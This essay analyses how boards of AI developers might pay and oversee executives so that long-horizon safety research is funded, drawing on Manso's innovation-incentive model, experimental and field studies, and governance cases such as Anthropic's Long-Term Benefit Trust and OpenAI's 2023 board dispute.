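Research often fails, so a board that wants to reward executives for funding it has to decide what to pay them when a project fails. Ordinary performance pay gives them nothing in that case. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) argues that this can be a mistake when a company wants its people to try new things. The best pay plan in Manso's model tolerates early failure, sometimes even rewards it, and pays the most for later success.

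### Why early success should earn nothing

The model covers two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period an employee can use an established method with a known chance of success, try a new method whose chance of success is unknown, or make little effort. The new method is less likely to succeed in the first period, but if it does, it looks better than the established method for the second. If it fails, the employee can go back to the established method. The company sees the results but not which method the employee chose.

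Suppose the established method has a 50% chance of working each time, while the new one has a 40% chance the first time and a 90% chance after it has worked once. Over two periods, an employee who uses only the established method averages one success. An employee who starts with the new method, and returns to the established one if it fails, averages 1.06. The company should want the employee to try the new method, even though it is more likely to fail in the first period. The table compares two ways of paying for the results.

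| Results | Chance with established method | Chance when trying the new one | Pay for every success | Pay for later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 25% | 36% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Success, then failure | 25% | 4% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Failure, then success | 25% | 30% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Failure twice | 25% | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| Average pay, established method | | | $100,000 | $75,000 |
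| Average pay, trying the new one | | | $106,000 | $102,000 |

If every success earns the same pay, trying the new method is worth only $6,000 more to the employee than sticking with the established one. Extra effort, a dislike of risk or a plan to leave early could easily outweigh that. The other plan is the same except that it pays nothing for a success followed by a failure. This change costs an employee who tries the new method $4,000 on average, because a new method that has worked once seldom fails the next time, but it costs one who sticks with the established method $25,000. The advantage of trying the new method grows to $27,000, and the company pays slightly less.

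A yearly bonus can't withhold that payment, because it rewards the first year before anyone knows how the second will go. Manso proves that no series of one-period contracts can match the best long-term contract for encouraging new methods. If the new method is demanding enough compared with the old one, one-period contracts can't get the employee to try it at all. So even a much better measure of research wouldn't fix this problem with a yearly safety bonus.

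Whether the company should go further and pay for failure depends on which results are the strongest evidence that the employee tried something new. In the example, two successes in a row are 1.44 times as likely with the new method and an early failure is only 1.2 times as likely, so it is cheaper to pay for the successes. But if the established method works 80% of the time, and the new one works 70% of the time at first and 95% after a success, an early failure is 1.5 times as likely with the new method, while two successes are barely more likely. Some payment for early failure then makes sense. Operational safety may well resemble this second case, since managers in Matějka and Ray's survey expected to meet most kinds of non-financial target about three times in four. A payment for failure would also reward idleness, so Manso's plan combines it with a large payment for later success.

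Job security also matters because the threat of dismissal after an early failure, though it discourages idleness, pushes people towards methods they already know. For executives, Manso suggests share options that take years to vest, a lower exercise price if the shares fall, generous severance pay and some protection from dismissal. Critics see most of these as rewards for poor performance. Manso claims only that they may be worth their cost where innovation matters.

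Several founders of AI developers already control most of the votes in their companies, so they can keep their jobs if a research programme fails. But they get no particular reward for a successful one unless it raises the share price. The managers below them, who may control many of the staff and chips, probably have more to fear from failure.

In the model, everyone can eventually see whether the work succeeded. This fits safety research badly, because a method for supervising very capable AI systems may look successful until such systems exist. But while the company in the model sees only results, a developer's board can see some of what executives do, such as how much computing power a research team gets. Manso notes that a company with even a rough signal of this kind should pay for both actions and results.

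### Lemonade, biology grants and patents

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory by having people run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried to sell anywhere else. The school was the most profitable location, but it needed almost the opposite recipe, with more sugar and less lemon, and a lower price. Anyone who moved there with the old recipe would do badly at first.

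| Pay plan | Ended at the school | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Half of profits from the last 10 periods only | 80% | 111 |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 102 |
| Half of profits from all 20 periods | 40% | 96 |

The researchers assigned the pay plans at random, so the differences between the groups are good evidence of the plans' effects. People paid a share of all profits mostly adjusted the old recipe. People on a fixed wage explored more but less carefully, and only 55% of them kept proper track of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who earned nothing until period 11. The group that earned nothing until period 11 also produced the highest profits for the lowest average pay.

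A threat of dismissal undid most of the benefit. Ederer and Manso told another group with the same delayed profit share that the experiment would end after period 10 if their early profits fell below a threshold. Of those who continued past period 10, only 45% finished at the school. A severance payment for people who missed the threshold raised this to 65%. That improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone's location at period 10, including people whose experiment ended there.

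The participants explored for themselves and saw a profit figure every few minutes, whereas an executive who funds research hears about it second-hand and mostly decides whether it continues. The result about dismissal seems the easiest to apply to AI developers, because a research leader who expects to lose the team if it has no results by December is in much the same position as the participants who faced the threshold. The benefit of delayed pay is harder to apply, because it relied on an accurate measure of late success.

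*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examined how different grants affected biologists' work over years. It compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the US government's National Institutes of Health. HHMI, a private American funder, tolerates early failure and gives its scientists long appointments and a lot of freedom, while the government grants have shorter review cycles and more specific goals. HHMI support increased a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number of papers among the most-cited 1% by an estimated 96%. The HHMI scientists also produced more papers that did worse than their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

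The blog Nintil calls the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and points out that HHMI concentrates on a narrow elite. The researchers adjusted for the scientists' earlier records, but HHMI's reviewers may have seen promise that those records didn't show. HHMI scientists also tend to have more money, which could explain part of the gain. The study is most useful as a guide to how a developer should treat its researchers, for example by reviewing a team every five years instead of every year, and is much less useful for working out how to make an executive want to do that.

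*Innovation and Incentives* (Lerner and Wulf, 2007) offers more direct evidence because it examines the pay of corporate research heads. It covers companies with central research organisations from the late 1980s, when many began to link research leaders' pay to the company's economic goals. Companies that gave their head of research more long-term incentives, such as options and restricted stock, had more heavily cited patents. Short-term incentives had no clear relationship with innovation.

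The study is the best match for executives at AI developers because it covers heads of research, who directed research without doing most of it. But the stock may not explain the result, since companies with promising research may have offered more of it or attracted leaders who wanted it. Patents also reward commercially useful inventions, so the result supports long-term pay for research in general more than for safety research. Unlike the heads of research in the study, a chief executive can move a lot of money to product teams.

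### A minimum standard for operational safety

A board could make operational safety a condition of receiving any bonus. For instance, executives would have to complete the agreed release tests and keep test environments isolated before they could earn a bonus for financial results. Operational work beyond those requirements would not increase the bonus, so the bonus would no longer draw effort away from research.

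In the three-task example, doubling the reward for operational safety raised effort on it from 0.18 to 0.61 and cut research by 40%. If the board instead requires operational effort of 0.30 and leaves the rewards unchanged, research falls by about 11%. The requirement displaces less research only because it calls for less operational effort than the bonus produced, and a requirement of 0.61 would displace exactly as much.

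The board's pay committee would normally decide whether executives had met the standard, perhaps on the advice of a safety committee. Because executives would lose the whole bonus if they missed the standard, they would be strongly tempted to cheat. If a $1 million bonus requires no more than five serious incidents in a year, a sixth would cost the executive all of it, so someone will want to classify that incident as minor. Standards that an outsider can check, such as whether an independent team can break out of a test environment, would be harder to manipulate than incident counts.

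Transocean's pay committee did something similar, though only after the fact, when it cancelled executives' entire bonuses for 2009 following four deaths. Some mining companies also cut executives' bonuses after deaths at work. No large AI developer has announced a minimum safety standard for its bonuses. Such a standard would be a sensible replacement for a bonus based on operational scores, but it would only limit the harm to research and would give executives no reason to fund it.

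### A research budget outside the bonus formula

A ring-fenced research budget protects the work more directly, particularly if the board also excludes the research cost from the profit figure that determines bonuses. An executive whose bonus is 1% of profit would then gain nothing from cancelling a $5 million project, which would otherwise add $50,000 to the bonus.

Bank of America used a version of this for experiments with new services, according to an earlier case study that Manso describes. A central fund paid for trials in 25 branches, so a failed trial did not reduce a division's budget. The bank also gave the team a target failure rate of 30%, to encourage it to try things that might not work. In the first year, only 10% of the trials failed. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to win over the rest of the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

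The bank's top executives considered raising the failure target to 40%. That might not have helped, since the team worried more about its standing than its budget. Safety researchers with guaranteed funding could feel the same pressure to produce something the product teams value, particularly if they hope to move to another team.

Executives could also get around the ring-fence by relabelling product work as research. Because the protected budget is excluded from the profit calculation, moving $5 million of product work into it would raise reported profit and add $50,000 to the bonus. Executives can also come to treat the ring-fenced minimum as a maximum. If a developer spends $60 million on long-horizon research and the board ring-fences $50 million, an executive may treat the other $10 million as available for something else.

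For these reasons, the board should decide what counts as long-horizon research, and someone other than the product executives should choose the projects. OpenAI's 2023 computing pledge came close to a ring-fence, but its terms were too vague to enforce. Some scientists propose that developers spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, but a developer could do that without funding any long-horizon work. A ring-fence with clear terms is probably the best of the pay-related options because it depends least on measuring results, though it can't make an executive care whether the research succeeds.

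### An award that outside experts judge years later

A board could give executives a stake in the results of safety research by tying part of their bonus to how a panel of outside experts judges the research years later. Long academic appointments and HHMI's reviews work in a broadly similar way for scientists. No AI developer is known to pay executives this way.

Suppose an executive has enough resources for an operational project or a research programme, but not both. Under plan A, a $1 million bonus depends on a yearly operational safety score. The executive would earn the full bonus by choosing the operational project and 60% of it by choosing the research programme, which leaves fewer people to work on the score.

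Under plan B, only $400,000 depends on the yearly score, and the other $600,000 depends on a panel's verdict after four years. The panel awards the full $600,000 for successful research and half for a well-run failure. The programme has a 50% chance of success, so this award is worth $450,000 on average, or about $307,000 today if the executive discounts future money at 10% a year.

| | Operational project | Research programme |
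|---|---|---|
| Plan A, yearly score | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Plan B, yearly score | $400,000 | $240,000 |
| Plan B, research award (value today) | $0 | $307,000 |
| Plan B, total | $400,000 | $547,000 |
| Plan B, total if leavers forfeit the award | $400,000 | $400,000 |

Plan A favours the operational project by $400,000, and plan B favours research by $147,000. In the last row, executives lose the award when they leave and 15% of them leave each year, so an executive has only a 52% chance of still being there for the verdict. The award is then worth about $160,000 today, and the advantage of research disappears. An executive who dislikes risk would prefer the operational project. Plan B therefore works only if people keep the award after they leave, which also means they can't lose it by falling out with a successor.

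If the payment for a well-run failure is too large, an executive could gain by funding hopeless research. At half the award, the programme is worth $445,000 to the executive even if it is certain to fail, which is still more than the operational project is worth. The next table shows the effect of smaller payments, assuming that executives who leave keep the award.

| Share of award for a well-run failure | Value of research with a 50% chance of success | Chance of success at which research matches the operational project |
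|---|---|---|
| None | $445,000 | 39% |
| One quarter | $496,000 | 19% |
| One half | $547,000 | Research is worth more at any chance |

Paying a quarter for failure seems better here. It makes a project with a one-in-five chance of success worth funding, but not a hopeless one. If failure paid nothing, the executive would avoid any project with less than a 39% chance of success, which could exclude much long-horizon research.

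Plan B also cuts the reward for operational safety by 60%. If the executive still has strong reasons to ship products, some of the effort this frees might go to shipping instead of research. A board that adopted the award would probably also want a minimum standard for operational safety.

### Could a panel judge the research?

The award depends on the panel judging the work well, but the people best able to do so are rarely independent. Leading safety researchers may have worked for the developer, hold its shares, or depend on it for access to models, and some will hope to work there. If the executives choose the panel, they can pick researchers who already like the projects. It would be better for the board's independent directors to appoint the panel for a single fixed term, pay fees that don't depend on the verdict, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company or a competitor.

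Panel members who know that a project failed will tend to see warning signs that nobody could have recognised at the start. To reduce this hindsight bias, the executive could submit a short statement before the work begins, estimating the chance of success and describing what a failure would teach. The panel could then assess, before learning the outcome, whether the project was worth trying. This would also help with hopeless projects, since an executive who gave one a 40% chance of success would have to justify that estimate.

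Even a careful panel will have trouble separating judgement from luck. An executive who picks four projects with a 50% chance each has a 69% chance of at least two successes. Someone with poorer judgement, whose projects each have a 30% chance, will still get at least two successes 35% of the time. The panel would need to examine how the executive chose the projects, because the number of successes over four years is weak evidence of judgement.

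Four years may also be the wrong interval, because some research will need longer and AI systems may finish or overtake other projects much sooner. If a team spends two years on a method and an AI system then finds a better one in a week, the panel has to decide whether the team failed. Judging the project by what people knew when they funded it would at least avoid punishing an executive for unexpected progress elsewhere.

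The panel needs access to the work to do any of this. Developers have good reasons to keep some safety research secret, because it concerns weaknesses in current models or the company's security. But an executive shouldn't control which results reach the people who decide the award. Panel members could read confidential material on the company's premises and choose for themselves which projects to examine in detail. The developer would have to accept some risk of leaks, and outsiders would have to trust a verdict without seeing all the reasons for it.

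It is harder to decide whether awards should cover safety research that also helps products. Executives soon had commercial reasons to fund reinforcement learning from human feedback, so an award for such work would mostly reward them for funding what they would have funded anyway. But excluding all research with commercial uses would penalise safety methods for being practical.

The panel could ask how much of the safety benefit would have existed without the executive's support, although nobody can answer that precisely. Other developers' use of the research might be a helpful sign. When a rival adopts a method for checking a model's reasoning, the benefit reaches people outside the company, and Hellmann and Thiele's model suggests that companies will undervalue this kind of research. Lerner and Wulf used a similar measure, patent citations. Other developers can adopt only what the company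 shares, though, so this test would disadvantage research that has to stay secret.

These weaknesses make the award a poor basis for a large part of anyone's pay at first. A developer could try it on a small scale with the managers who allocate staff and computing power to research, and have two panels judge the same projects separately. If the panels often disagreed, the board would know that the award depended mostly on chance.

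### Oversight instead of a safety bonus

A board could decide that safety is too hard to measure and pay no safety bonus at all. Directors would instead set the research budget, question executives about it and replace them if they neglected it. This avoids drawing effort towards whatever a safety bonus would measure. But if executives keep strong commercial incentives, they can shift their effort to products, as in the three-task example, so the directors would need enough independence and information to challenge them.

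Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's directors, is the best-known attempt to provide that independence. The directors the trustees choose can decide how much research to protect and whether to pay for it, but the trustees don't run the company or set executives' pay.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain the arrangement in more detail in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They were the company's outside lawyers on the project, so they know the documents well but are not neutral judges of them. The company picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can request information they reasonably need, but the company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit.

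Stockholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure. The founders' entity now has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If the rule still applies and those votes count towards the majority, stockholders could not use it without the founders' support. That would protect the trust from outside investors but make its independence from the founders harder to judge.

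The trust may also share the bias towards operational safety. In 2023 Anthropic said the trust could ensure that leaders had incentives to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attacks by nation states. Both are operational work as defined here. The company expected the trust to deal with long-range issues and extreme events, not day-to-day decisions, but a research programme can shrink through a series of such decisions about who gets chips and engineers. Only one of the five original trustees, Paul Christiano, ran an organisation devoted to technical AI safety research. Trustees and directors would probably need expert advice to notice that a programme was in trouble, and the outside panel could provide it even if no bonuses depended on its assessment.

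Formal power over executives can also fail when a board tries to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors were replaced. The dispute was not about a research budget, so it doesn't show how a board would fare in one that was. But directors who can't dismiss a chief executive without losing the staff will find it hard to enforce lesser demands.

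Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. The committee could set the minimum operational standard and protect the research budget, and a legal requirement would be harder to drop under commercial pressure than a voluntary one. The law would have to cover listed companies too, which now include Anthropic and the owner of xAI. It would also have to define the committee's powers when executives disagree with it, because a committee that can only advise could not stop a research team from losing its computing power.

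Oversight has more potential than a bonus to influence founders, because their shares are worth far more than any plausible safety award. The managers below them would probably respond more to a protected research budget and some security if their research fails than to the remote chance that a trustee intervenes.
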